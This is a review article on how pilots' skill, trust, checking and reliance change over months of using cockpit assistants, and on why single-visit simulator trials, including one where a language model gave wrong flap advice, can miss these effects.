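# Long-term human adaptation to AI assistants and what it means for evaluating their safety

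## How people's use of an assistant changes over months

Long-term adaptation is a lasting change in how a person works, caused by repeated use of an assistant. An assistant is a system that advises, warns or acts for a person who stays responsible for the task. It can be conventional automation, such as an autopilot that follows rules written by engineers, or machine-learned AI, whose behaviour is learned from data. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, have studied this kind of change in cockpits, control rooms and cars for decades. Research on AI assistants is much newer, and most of its theory comes from that earlier work.

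Most evaluations of assistants can miss safety effects of changes in use over months because they are single-visit trials, in which each participant uses the assistant during one visit of a few hours or a day. A repeated-exposure study observes the same people over several uses, from a few sessions to years. Such studies are scarce, which Mbelekani and Bengler (2023), in *Systemizing Long-Term Research*, attribute largely to cost and the difficulty of deciding how long a study needs to be. In-service monitoring, which collects data on real use after a regulator has approved a system or a company has released it, can fill some of the gap, but by then people already depend on the system.

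### One pilot, two flights

A hypothetical pilot's airline installs a machine-learned assistant in the cockpit. It recommends when to begin the descent and warns her when speed or height departs from the plan. On her first flight with it, she enters the arrival route incorrectly, notices, and spends half a minute fixing it. She works out the descent herself and compares her answer with the recommendation. All she knows about the system comes from the manual and a morning's briefing.

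By her two-hundredth flight, the pilot no longer fumbles the entries. Her mental model, meaning her working idea of what the assistant does and when it fails, now comes from experience. She has found that it does well on long straight arrivals and reacts late when controllers shorten the route. This is partly true of the system and partly an accident of the routes she flies. Her reliance, meaning how far she acts on the assistant's output or leaves work to it, has also risen. She checks perhaps one recommendation in ten. Some of the time she saves goes to the radio or the weather at the destination, and some goes unused. She has not worked out a descent in her head since the spring, so nobody knows how fast she could do it if the assistant failed during an engine fire.

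Between the two flights, the pilot's skill with the tool has changed, and so have her mental model of it, her reliance on it, her checking, her use of the freed time and her unaided skill. These can change independently. For example, she can follow every recommendation and still check each one, or become very quick with the tool while still misunderstanding its failures. Measuring these changes requires different comparisons. The immediate effect is the difference the assistant makes to a first-time user. The habituation effect is the difference between practised and first-time users when both have the assistant at the same moment. The global effect combines the two by comparing people who have always had the assistant with people who never have. The skilling effect compares how former users and people who never had the assistant perform without it. A negative skilling effect means deskilling,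 the loss of ability to do the task unaided.

### Practice and the power law

Of all these changes, the growth of skill with the tool has the tidiest theory. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described it in 1981 as the power law of practice: performance improves fast at first and then ever more slowly. In its simplest form,

E(N) = E(1) × N^(−α)

where E(N) is the error rate on the Nth use (or the time the task takes), E(1) is the rate on the first use, and α is a positive number that sets how fast the person learns. Each doubling of practice removes the same fraction of the errors that remain. With α = 0.5 and 8 errors on the first use, the rate is about 5.7 on the second, 4 on the fourth, 2.8 on the eighth and 2 on the sixteenth. The fraction is about 29% each time, but each doubling takes twice as many uses as the one before.

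Mbelekani and Yang (2023), in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, describe the law as improvement up to a plateau. They recognise that shape in studies of drivers, several of which found stable behaviour or understanding within about five uses. The simple formula has no plateau, because the rate keeps falling, though by less with each use. In the example, it falls from 2.00 at the sixteenth use to 1.94 at the seventeenth, a difference that no study of ordinary size would detect. By the hundredth use it has fallen to 0.8, 60% lower than at the sixteenth. A researcher who compares each session only with the last will therefore report that learning has levelled off, when often the change per session has become too small for the study to measure.

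A fuller version of the formula allows for a real floor and for earlier experience:

E(N) = A + B × (N + P)^(−α)

Here A is the error rate that remains after any amount of practice, B scales the part that practice removes, and P counts the practice a person brings from similar tools. A pilot who has used a related system in another aircraft starts further along the curve, so in a short trial she will seem to learn very little. Mbelekani and Bengler add the case of people who return to a system after a long break and find it updated. These people are neither novices nor practised users. This may be the normal case for an AI assistant whose supplier changes the model every few months. If so, it is unclear what N should count.

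If each pilot's errors fall exponentially but at widely different rates, the group average can follow a power law even though no single pilot's errors do. The long tail of the average then comes from slow learners, and a trial that reports only the mean would not show them.

The law also applies more narrowly than its name suggests. It fits tasks that people do often and whose results they can see. That includes typing in a route but not catching the assistant's rare mistakes, which most flights give pilots no chance to practice. Practice can teach bad habits too. Mbelekani and Yang discuss the idea that a system may be easy to learn to misuse. A pilot who discovers that she can cancel a certain warning unread, without consequence, will get faster at canceling it.

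### Trust follows what people see

Skill with the tool is a poor guide to how closely a person watches it. To explain monitoring, most researchers start from trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review, which covers conventional automation, separates this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the assistant completely and still fly the descent by hand because setting it up would take longer.

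Trust and reliance then form a loop. A person usually has to rely on a system to find out how well it works. If it works well, trust grows, and with it reliance. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust moved in process-control experiments. The textbook form of such an equation is

dT/dt = (P − T) / τ

where T is trust, P is the performance the person perceives, on the same scale, and τ is a time constant. Trust moves towards perceived performance, quickly if τ is small and slowly if it is large. After a fault it drops over a period rather than at one stroke, and after a repair it climbs back with the same sort of delay. In the experiments that Lee and See cite, a time-series equation of this family accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. They speak of inertia: today's reliance depends on last week's performance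 as well as on today's.

P is the weak spot in the loop because a person who has stopped looking perceives fewer faults. Lee and See note that people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing even though the system occasionally fails. In their terms, calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability, and overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability. Experience can improve calibration by supplying evidence about the system, but only while the person keeps collecting that evidence.

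Distrust can also sustain itself. A pilot who distrusts the assistant flies by hand, so she doesn't see how well it performs and has no reason to change her mind. The effect is stronger for a system that controls the aircraft, which she can judge only while it is in control, than for one that merely highlights traffic on a display, which she can watch whether or not she acts on it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why operators' trust in automatic controllers did not fully recover after the controllers became more reliable. They also point out that small differences in initial trust can lead one person to use the automation all the time and another never to use it, in which case an average reliance of 50% would not describe anyone in the sample.

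Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Operators who trust their own skill more than the system tend to take manual control, while those with little confidence in themselves tend to leave the work to the automatic controller. This suggests that if an operator's unaided skill declines over months and she notices, her confidence will fall and she will rely on the assistant even more, although the assistant hasn't changed. A short study would miss this slow feedback loop. This is an inference from the theory, and Lee and See report no experiment long enough to test it.

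Researchers disagree about how trust begins. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe three-stage accounts that start with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict the system. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started with something like faith in its purpose, then formed a view of its dependability, and only later of its predictability. Lee and See resolve the conflict by dropping the idea of fixed stages and proposing that trust grows out of whatever information a person has at the time. On the first day, most of that information comes from the briefing, so a single-visit trial partly measures how the experimenters introduced the assistant.

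### Complacency as a shift of attention

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has so far worked well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and attributed it to competition for attention rather than a lack of discipline. It occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Checking an assistant takes attention away from other tasks, so when the checks keep finding nothing wrong, the person attends more to those tasks and checks less often. The person doesn't notice faults that appear and disappear between checks, so these faults don't prompt more frequent checking.

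The experiments that Lee and See review fit this account. People who supervised highly reliable automation alongside other tasks often missed its failures, while people whose only task was to watch it caught almost all of them. To check that this didn't depend on using novices or unrealistically frequent failures, researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, and they got the same result. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice is very good, however, at removing errors in handling the tool. In one experiment, participants detected later failures of the automation substantially better after they had spent ten minutes doing the monitored task by hand.

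Complacency may be rational. Lee and See mention the view that people weigh the attention that checking takes against the probability of a failure. On this view, a check is worth making only while the chance of a fault, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the value of whatever else the person could attend to. A pilot who still verified everything on flight 200 would be wasting attention needed for the radio and the weather. This view has merit, but the pilot has to estimate the chance of a fault from the faults she has noticed, which raises the problem with perceived performance again, and she has no way to estimate it for kinds of failure that have not happened yet. An evaluator doesn't need to settle whether people are to blame for checking less. If the safety case for an assistant relies on a human checking every recommendation, sensible people who check one in ten have removed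 most of that protection.

Automation bias is a related term for errors in the decision itself, when a person follows the assistant's wrong advice or misses something because the assistant failed to flag it. It overlaps with complacency, since someone who checks less is more likely to make both kinds of mistake. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* involved both. Lee and See recount that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by type of failure, linking incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They study both at the first failure after a run of correct performance. This first failure matters most in actual use, and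 it is the hardest to study because each participant can experience it only once.

### Bainbridge's irony

Complacency affects whether a person notices that something is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what happens next, when the person has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that human-factors researchers still treat as a starting point, she argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them.

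Her argument starts with engineers automating the normal running of a process and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then spends most of the day watching, which people do badly. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive to rare visual events for more than about half an hour. Meanwhile the operator gets less practice at running the process, so both her manual skill and her ability to diagnose faults fade. When the automation fails, she has to take over abruptly, with part of her attention elsewhere, in a situation that probably calls for more than ordinary skill because it is by definition one the engineers did not automate.

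Each improvement in reliability makes failures rarer, but it also leaves the operator with less practice at handling them and less reason to watch for them. This explains the irony in Bainbridge's paper that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may become. More generally, according to a slide presentation on NASA's website, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it performs correctly and greater problems when it fails.

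The article in Communications of the ACM applies the argument to generative AI and illustrates it with China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 the pilots of that Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, the captain became disoriented, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. The airline industry addresses this risk with simulator training in which instructors introduce faults, so that pilots practise tasks the automation normally handles. Few office workers who use an AI assistant have comparable training. The article adds that users build a mental model of a system by interacting with it, which is harder with present-day AI because the systems are so complex and their false output can look plausible.

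Bainbridge's claim is limited to how ready people are when automation fails. Total harm can still fall if the failures become rare enough, and how much skill people lose has to be measured.

### Behavioural adaptation and its stages

Traffic researchers began studying how drivers adapt to safety measures after finding that the measures improved safety less than engineers had expected. They call this behavioural adaptation, which the OECD defined in 1990 as behaviour that may follow a change to the road, the vehicle or its users and that the people who introduced the change did not intend. Antilock brakes are the classic example. A driver whose car stops more reliably can keep the old distance and be safer, or follow more closely and arrive a little sooner. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a study in which drivers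 with such brakes left less distance to the car ahead. Researchers call it risk compensation when people give up part of a safety gain for something else they want.

Unlike complacency, this mechanism does not require the person to overlook anything. A driver who uses the extra safety margin from antilock brakes may be judging the brakes accurately. Similarly, a pilot can use the time that automation frees to watch the weather or do paperwork. An evaluation that assumes she will watch the weather will be too optimistic if she does paperwork instead.

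Adaptation doesn't always go in the same direction, however. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios list some studies in which users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, paid less attention to the road, and others that found no significant change in speed or following distance. In a month-long study of a collision-avoidance system, longer exposure improved drivers' understanding and responses. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also interviewed 60 Australian drivers and heard about fading skills, a changed sense of risk, less engagement in driving and changed reactions to warnings. The drivers were relying on memory, and some had hardly used the systems in their cars, so the interviews are more useful for identifying changes to look for than for estimating how common they are.

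Traffic researchers have also proposed stages. One scheme has three: an immediate stage, when the driver first interacts with the system; a short-term stage, over days or weeks; and a long-term stage, over weeks or months. Mbelekani and Bengler report a more detailed scheme by Martens and Jenssen, with five stages: first encounter (one to six hours), learning (three to four weeks), trust (one to six months), adjustment (six to twelve months), and readjustment (one to two years). In that scheme, a single-visit trial lasting an afternoon falls within the first encounter, before the learning stage begins.

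The durations may be misleading because, as Mbelekani and Bengler point out, they partly measure how long a person has had an equipped vehicle rather than how long they have used the system. Someone who has owned a car for a year but switched on its cruise control only six times is still new to using it. For a warning system, the number of warnings may be a better measure than hours of use. Two hundred flights take a few months for a pilot who flies twice a day but may take years for one who flies long-haul.

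Novelty also makes the early stages harder to interpret, because people tend to try harder with a new tool and take more interest in it. Mbelekani and Bengler cite estimates that this effect takes about two months to become minimal, and they warn that shorter studies may be biased towards favourable results. The estimates come largely from research on learning technology, so the two-month figure may not apply to cockpits, but novelty could still make an assistant look better there at first than it would later.

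### Equations for people and AI together

Most of these theories remain verbal, with arrows from trust to reliance and back. Some recent work tries to write such feedback down for people and AI. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, represent a person's abilities by two quantities from intelligence research: fluid intelligence X, which is reasoning in unfamiliar situations, and crystallized intelligence Y, which is knowledge and skill that a person has built up through learning. In outline, with constant terms omitted, the equations have the form

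dX/dt = a(M) × X + b(M) × Y

dY/dt = c(M) × X + d(M) × Y

where M is the capability of the machine. The coefficients a and d say how each ability feeds back on itself, and b and c how each feeds the other. M changes them through Hill functions, curves that rise and then saturate. Because M moves much faster than human abilities, the authors treat it as having settled and study the two slow equations alone.

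In the model, if AI weakens c (the contribution of reasoning to knowledge) far enough, the stable level at which abilities would otherwise settle can disappear. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a small further change in a coefficient removes the stable level. In another range, where accumulated knowledge holds reasoning back instead of supporting it, reasoning and knowledge can begin to oscillate.

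All of this follows from the model's couplings, which are assumptions. Jolakoski and colleagues did not observe people whose coefficients shifted as AI improved. They say that irreversible decline caused by AI is a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question, and that the AI studies so far are mostly short or correlational. The model shows only that a slow, smooth change in a coefficient could end in an abrupt change of outcome if the couplings have this form. Extrapolating a straight line from the first few weeks could miss such a change.

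Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, take a simpler route that leads more directly to measurement. They define a drift rate for unaided skill,

drift = (Q(t2) − Q(t1)) / (t2 − t1)

where Q is a person's performance in a test with the AI switched off, at two points in time. Negative drift can coexist with excellent assisted results, so a study that records only assisted work would never find it. Their simulation proves less than the definition offers. The simulated people lose skill at a rate that the authors set. Even with that rate at zero, the human and the AI together never beat the better of the two alone until the authors added a term through which human skill improved the joint output. The finding restates how they built the model. The test with the AI off is useful whether or not the model is right.

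### A worked example

A little arithmetic is enough to show why the different speeds of adaptation matter to an evaluation. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose pilots make 8 handling errors per 1,000 flights when they first fly with a new assistant, 2 per 1,000 on their sixteenth flight with it and 0.8 per 1,000 on their hundredth. These rates follow the power law with α = 0.5. The assistant's own error rate stays at 10 per 1,000 flights. On the first flight, pilots check nearly everything and miss 10% of the assistant's errors. They miss 20% by flight 16 and 60% by flight 100. Each handling error and each missed assistant error counts as one unit of harm.

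| Per 1,000 flights | Flight 1 | Flight 16 | Flight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling errors | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Errors by the assistant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that pilots miss | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Missed assistant errors | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total harm | 9 | 4 | 6.8 |

In a trial that stops at flight 16, harm falls from 9 to 4, which could reasonably be reported as a success. A forecast for flight 100 that combined the 0.8 handling errors predicted by the learning curve with the assumption that pilots still miss 20% of the assistant's errors would give a total of 2.8, but the actual total is 6.8. Pilots are still better off than on their first day, but harm is 70% above the last value the trial recorded and has been rising. The table doesn't show whether pilots are better off than they would be without an assistant, because it has no column for pilots without one.

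The rise in harm is not inevitable. If the assistant erred only twice per 1,000 flights and pilots missed the same shares of its errors, the totals would be 8.2, 2.4 and 2.0, so harm would still be lower at flight 100 than at flight 16. The break-even rate is 3 errors per 1,000 flights, where the growth in missed errors exactly cancels the remaining gain in handling. Bainbridge would object to holding the shares fixed, because pilots have less reason to check a more reliable assistant. If they check less, they miss a larger share of its errors, and the break-even rate falls.

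The early part of the change would also be hard to detect in the short trial. If the assistant makes 10 errors per 1,000 flights, distributed at random, about 85% of pilots will complete their first sixteen flights without an assistant error. Across forty pilots with sixteen flights each, there would be six or seven errors in total, of which the pilots would miss about one. One missed error is too little data to show whether pilots miss 10% or 20% of errors, or that the share is rising toward 60%.

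## Single-visit trials with pilots in simulators and test aircraft

The invented trial in the last example followed each pilot for sixteen flights, but real trials of new cockpit assistants are much shorter. A pilot typically comes in once, gets a briefing, flies with the assistant one to three times and answers some questions. At least two trials this short have still uncovered serious faults.

### Current trials

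In autumn 2025 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) invited 21 commercial pilots to fly a cockpit simulator with AIR-DA, an assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed within a European research project called JARVIS. According to DLR (2025), AIR-DA uses several AI algorithms. On the ground it follows the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control and helps with the resulting instructions. In cruise it supports decisions about the rest of the flight, and later it helps the pilot prepare for landing.

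Each pilot flew three situations twice, once with AIR-DA and once without. The researchers used eye tracking to see how pilots divided their attention, recorded their strategic decisions, and assessed their workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening around the aircraft). The team also wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI before they trust it enough, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's service for research results. In November 2025 DLR was still evaluating the data, and the results are not public.

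When pilots fly each situation twice, once with the assistant and once without, researchers can compare each pilot's two flights, so differences in skill between pilots don't affect the comparison. However, pilots know what is coming the second time unless the researchers change the details. Alternating the order spreads this advantage evenly over assisted and unassisted flights, but half of all the flights still contain no surprise.

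Two other teams have tested assistants in flight. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach) describes a language-model assistant that runs on an iPad. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents, here checklists and manuals, and the model answers from the passages found. Twenty-four pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The team measured workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed failures that were hard to interpret. It announced a paper but had not finished the analysis. It had already built a new version that talks and can process images, so the flight results will describe an assistant that has since been replaced. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by the same Stanford group, which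 connected a language model to a flight simulator so that its advice could draw on live flight data and weather as well as the aircraft's documents.

In the other, smaller airborne trial, four test pilots made four flights in a four-seat light aircraft in May 2025 with the digital co-pilot of DARWIN, another European project. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* lists the emergencies the pilots acted out: a drowsy pilot, an incapacitated pilot (for which the system started an automatic landing), and passengers with mild and severe medical problems. DLR calls the trials successful but gives no figures for pilot performance.

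HAIKU, a third European project, had six use cases, two of them in the cockpit. By February 2024 all six had gone through a first round of validation, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. One of the cockpit assistants helps a solo pilot recover from a startle, the reflex that follows a sudden event such as a lightning strike. In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues tested a prototype with five pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The prototype pulses the cockpit lighting to pace the pilot's breathing, taps a slow heartbeat on the wrist, and draws coloured boxes around instruments the pilot has neglected. It could not yet detect a startle, so an experimenter decided when to switch the support on.

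After about 20 minutes of training, all five pilots flew an approach on which lightning struck the aircraft and the automation disconnected. Three of them also flew a take-off on which cargo broke loose. The boxes helped some pilots, including one who had missed a change in speed until a box directed him to it. But the eye tracker repeatedly failed to register that pilots were looking at certain instruments. Red boxes therefore stayed on the screen and multiplied, and pilots no longer knew where to look first. Nobody noticed the heartbeat during the scenarios, and several pilots were too busy to attend to their breathing. Duchevet and colleagues rightly reported no significance tests with only five participants, and they note that 20 minutes is short compared with normal training on a new system.

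HAIKU's other cockpit assistant helps a crew choose a new route or destination in bad weather. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues asked six airline pilots to think aloud as they went through three versions of an interactive mock-up. The pilots rated every version above 5 out of 10 for usefulness compared with being alone in the cockpit. They tended to prefer the version that offered three routes and left the choice to them. Their general trust in AI, which averaged 2.75 out of 5, did not change over the session. When a version offered only one route, pilots decided quickly, and Hentati and colleagues suspect that some accepted a route that was not best for them. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (2024), dos Reis, Villani and colleagues planned to move from exploratory simulations to a high-fidelity trial of the final concept.

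Small samples are normal in these trials. *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, a review of cockpit assistants by Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), describes tests with three, five, seven and eight pilots. Seven pilots flew approaches with HARVIS, a machine-learned system that recommends when to abandon a landing. They made better and faster decisions with it, but their overall workload did not fall, and the researchers noted a risk of complacency. Five pilots flew with an assistant that called out neglected instruments. It slightly raised their workload in easy landings and tended to help in difficult ones. In a larger trial for a master's thesis at DLR, Ternus (2024) tested an advisory system with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator and found them willing to use it.

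### Wrong advice about the flaps

The clearest example of harm comes from the trial in *A Pilot Study*, which was partly a demonstration of LISA, an alerting agent built by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues. LISA, which combines rules with machine learning, compares the aircraft's state with past accidents and alerts pilots without being asked. The trial compared it with Claude 3 Opus, a general language model that pilots had to question by text or voice and that could retrieve passages from aircraft manuals and other aviation material.

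Twenty-three pilots took part, most of them private pilots. Each had ten minutes to get used to a desktop simulator by flying a familiar type of light aircraft near sea level. They then had unlimited time to plan a flight from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded Beech G36. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C, which made the air so thin that the aircraft could barely climb. They modelled the two scenarios on fatal accidents.

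In the first scenario, the engine was producing less than full power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the expected minimum of 2,650. The right decision was not to take off. All eleven pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA stayed on the ground.

In the second scenario the engine worked normally, but the wind favoured the more dangerous runway, and the manual called for take-off with the flaps up. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, so many pilots assumed they should extend them. Every pilot with LISA climbed to a safe height, but only four of the eleven in the language-model group did, even with two attempts.

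By then, nine of the eleven pilots had become frustrated with the language model after the first scenario and stopped using it. The other two asked it about the flaps, and it wrongly applied the rule for training aircraft to the G36. Both pilots crashed. Arnold and colleagues describe this as the first report of a language model's hallucination, a confident false statement, contributing to a simulated fatal accident.

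It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the model's answer contributed to the crashes. Both pilots who consulted the model crashed, but so did five of the nine who did not. If the advice had made no difference, there would still have been a 38% chance that both pilots who consulted it were among the seven who crashed. The sequence of events is better evidence. Arnold and colleagues describe a pilot who had doubts about the flaps until the model's answer settled them, and without the model, a pilot with the same doubts might have opened the manual.

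LISA works by comparing a flight with accident records, and the scenarios recreated accidents, so its favourable result is mainly evidence about dangers that resemble past accidents. The trial also had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether giving pilots a language model was worse than giving them no assistant.

Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit without human pilots. But the agents still left out steps and departed from procedure where general knowledge conflicted with the rules for a particular aircraft, the same kind of error as the flap advice.

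### Over-reliance in a 90-minute session

An assistant can mislead pilots without giving false information. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 airline pilots decided where to divert when they could not reach their destination. The assistant was conventional automation that scored airports with a formula the researchers had tuned by hand. The formula was still complex enough that pilots could not easily work out why one airport scored higher than another.

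Zhang and colleagues divided the pilots into four groups of eight. The first saw a plain table of airports. The second saw the same table with up to three recommended airports. The third got no recommendations but could watch the table throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in colour. The fourth had the highlights during normal flight and recommendations once an emergency began. After a detailed introduction, each pilot dealt with three incidents in the same order: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of the destination airport.

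A power cut had closed Hamburg airport, and the assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. This was a trap, because every other flight bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up. The assistant had no information about traffic. The researchers had told pilots that it considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors too.

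Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of eight with the plain table, four of eight with highlights alone, and three of eight with highlights followed by recommendations. The colours still influenced some pilots who saw no recommendations, because the assistant marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and elsewhere in red. Pilots who judged the runways perfectly usable said the red was hard to ignore.

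With eight pilots in each group, the sixfold difference is suggestive rather than firm. Zhang and colleagues' one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.02, but their 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, which just includes 1, or no difference. They also made three comparisons with the plain table, and a standard correction for that would lower the significance threshold to 0.017, which the result narrowly misses. The pilots' spoken reasoning makes the result more convincing. Three pilots set the recommendations aside and generated their own options, and two of those three were the only pilots in their group who thought of the traffic.

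The recommendations did not reliably save time either. After the engine failure, pilots with any form of support decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. In the medical emergency, the most urgent scenario, pilots who saw only recommendations were no faster than those with the plain table. Pilots who had also watched the highlights beforehand were 82 seconds faster than those who saw only the recommendation, although the difference was statistically weak. They had already settled on Casablanca as the place to go in a hurry, and the recommendation only confirmed that choice.

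This trial also shows how hard it is to separate first use from adaptation. Zhang and colleagues put the incident with the best recommendation first to build trust, because a real system would be right most of the time. Almost every pilot agreed with the assistant in the second incident as well. By the Hamburg closure, then, the pilots had seen two pieces of sound advice. Perhaps six of eight would have accepted Hanover the first time they used the system, or perhaps the two earlier successes had made them less cautious. Since all the pilots met the incidents in the same order, the data fit both explanations.

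The table shows each pilot's exposure in the main trials. The last column excludes unassisted runs for the Air Force, diversion and AIR-DA trials.

| Trial | Pilots | Familiarisation | Use of the assistant per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-DA (DLR) | 21 | Not stated | 3 simulator flights |
| Stanford and US Air Force (Beach) | 24 | Not stated | 1 flight scenario |
| DARWIN (DLR) | 4 | Not stated | 4 flights in all |
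| Startle assistant (Duchevet and colleagues) | 5 | About 20 minutes | 1 or 2 simulator flights |
| Rerouting assistant (Hentati and colleagues) | 6 | Guided walkthrough | 3 versions of a mock-up |
| LISA and language model (Arnold and colleagues) | 23 | 10 minutes in the simulator | 2 or 3 simulator flights |
| Diversion support (Zhang and colleagues) | 32 | Detailed introduction | 3 decisions |

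### Problems that appear on the first day

Small trials are good at finding problems that affect many users. If a display confuses half of all pilots, the chance that it confuses at least one of five is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. That is why five pilots were enough to expose the boxes that would not disappear. A trial with five pilots would reveal a problem that affects one pilot in twenty only 23% of the time, and a trial with 21 pilots would reveal it about 66% of the time.

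Some of these problems concern workload. The pilots in the FOCUS trial had a separate screen that showed their heart rate and let them control the assistant. None found the heart-rate display useful, because they had no attention left for it once the emergency began. More practice may help pilots follow the lights, but it will not give them spare time during an electrical failure at low altitude. A developer can reasonably act on such a finding without waiting for a longer study.

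Other first-day problems may disappear with practice. The pilots who walked through HAIKU's rerouting mock-up struggled to understand one of its three priorities, "pilot cognitive comfort", and Hentati and colleagues concluded that users would need training on what it meant. An evaluator who treated this confusion as permanent would underrate the assistant.

Pilots' remarks can also suggest what might happen after the first day. In the diversion trial, nine pilots said that seeing the table throughout normal flight helped them get to know the system, which would make it easier to use in an emergency. One warned that a pilot who opens such a tool only in an emergency will still be wondering whether to believe it. These pilots have relevant experience, but their remarks are a hypothesis about repeated use that the trial could not test.

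### Complacency after twenty minutes

Single-visit trials can detect some adaptation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, found it within one laboratory session. In a computer-based flight simulation, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a conventional automatic routine monitored the engine instruments and dealt with malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

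The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting far fewer of the routine's failures than the other group. The drop in detection can therefore happen on the first day of use. When watching the instruments was the only task, both groups detected failures very well, as the attention account of complacency predicts.

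The participants adapted this quickly because they were handling other work at the same time and because they experienced long stretches in which the automation dealt with one malfunction after another. Dozens of malfunctions occurred in twenty minutes, while an airline pilot might need months to see an assistant handle as many. Adaptation that takes little time may therefore be slow when measured by the number of events a person has to learn from.

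Most trials of cockpit assistants don't reproduce those conditions. In the diversion trial, each scenario began a couple of minutes before the incident, so pilots had no time to get bored or to learn that checking the assistant rarely revealed a problem. To capture early complacency, a trial would need a quiet hour in which the assistant performed correctly before the first fault, which is expensive when pilots charge about 150 euros for 90 minutes.

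Trust can fall just as quickly. Nine of the eleven pilots with the language model abandoned it after a single scenario. In *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), 30 A320 pilots faced false alerts from conventional safety systems in a simulator. Their distrust of the affected system rose, and they switched it off in 38% of cases. A single visit is long enough to record such a reaction, but not to find out whether the pilots would have switched the system back on the next day or the next month.

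### Relative and absolute validity

The usefulness of a simulator result depends on how closely pilots' behaviour in the simulator matches their behaviour in a real aircraft. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as real flight. It has relative validity if the values don't match but the differences between conditions have the same direction and roughly the same relative size as in real flight.

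Suppose pilots in a simulator take 120 seconds to choose an airport without an assistant and 80 seconds with it. In the aircraft, where they also have to talk to controllers and cabin crew, they take 180 and 120 seconds. The simulator then has relative validity for decision time, because the assistant saves a third of the time in both places. It lacks absolute validity, because unaided pilots take a minute longer in the aircraft than in the simulator. An evaluator could therefore use the simulator to find out whether the assistant speeds up decisions, but not to predict whether pilots will finish before the fuel runs low.

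A simulator can be valid for some measures and poor for others. Arnold and colleagues used a consumer flight simulator with desktop controls, which gave pilots little bodily sensation of flight and no proper peripheral vision, so the researchers allowed a second attempt in the harder scenario. The crash rates of that group are therefore not a forecast for real G36 pilots. The finding that pilots overlooked a weak engine reading is less affected, because it depends on the instruments rather than the feel of the controls. Smith and colleagues made the same distinction in their trial, avoiding scenarios in which the aircraft was at risk of crashing because they could not measure response times accurately on controls that differed from those of a real aircraft.

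Relative validity is easier to achieve but not guaranteed. In the diversion trial, each pilot worked alone in a cockpit that normally holds two. A first officer might have asked about the traffic at Hanover, and that question would have most helped the pilots who received recommendations, because they overlooked the traffic most often. With two pilots, the gap between the groups could therefore shrink or disappear, or it could persist if both looked at the same screen and accepted the same airport. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this departure from normal practice, and accepted it because pairs of pilots are hard to recruit.

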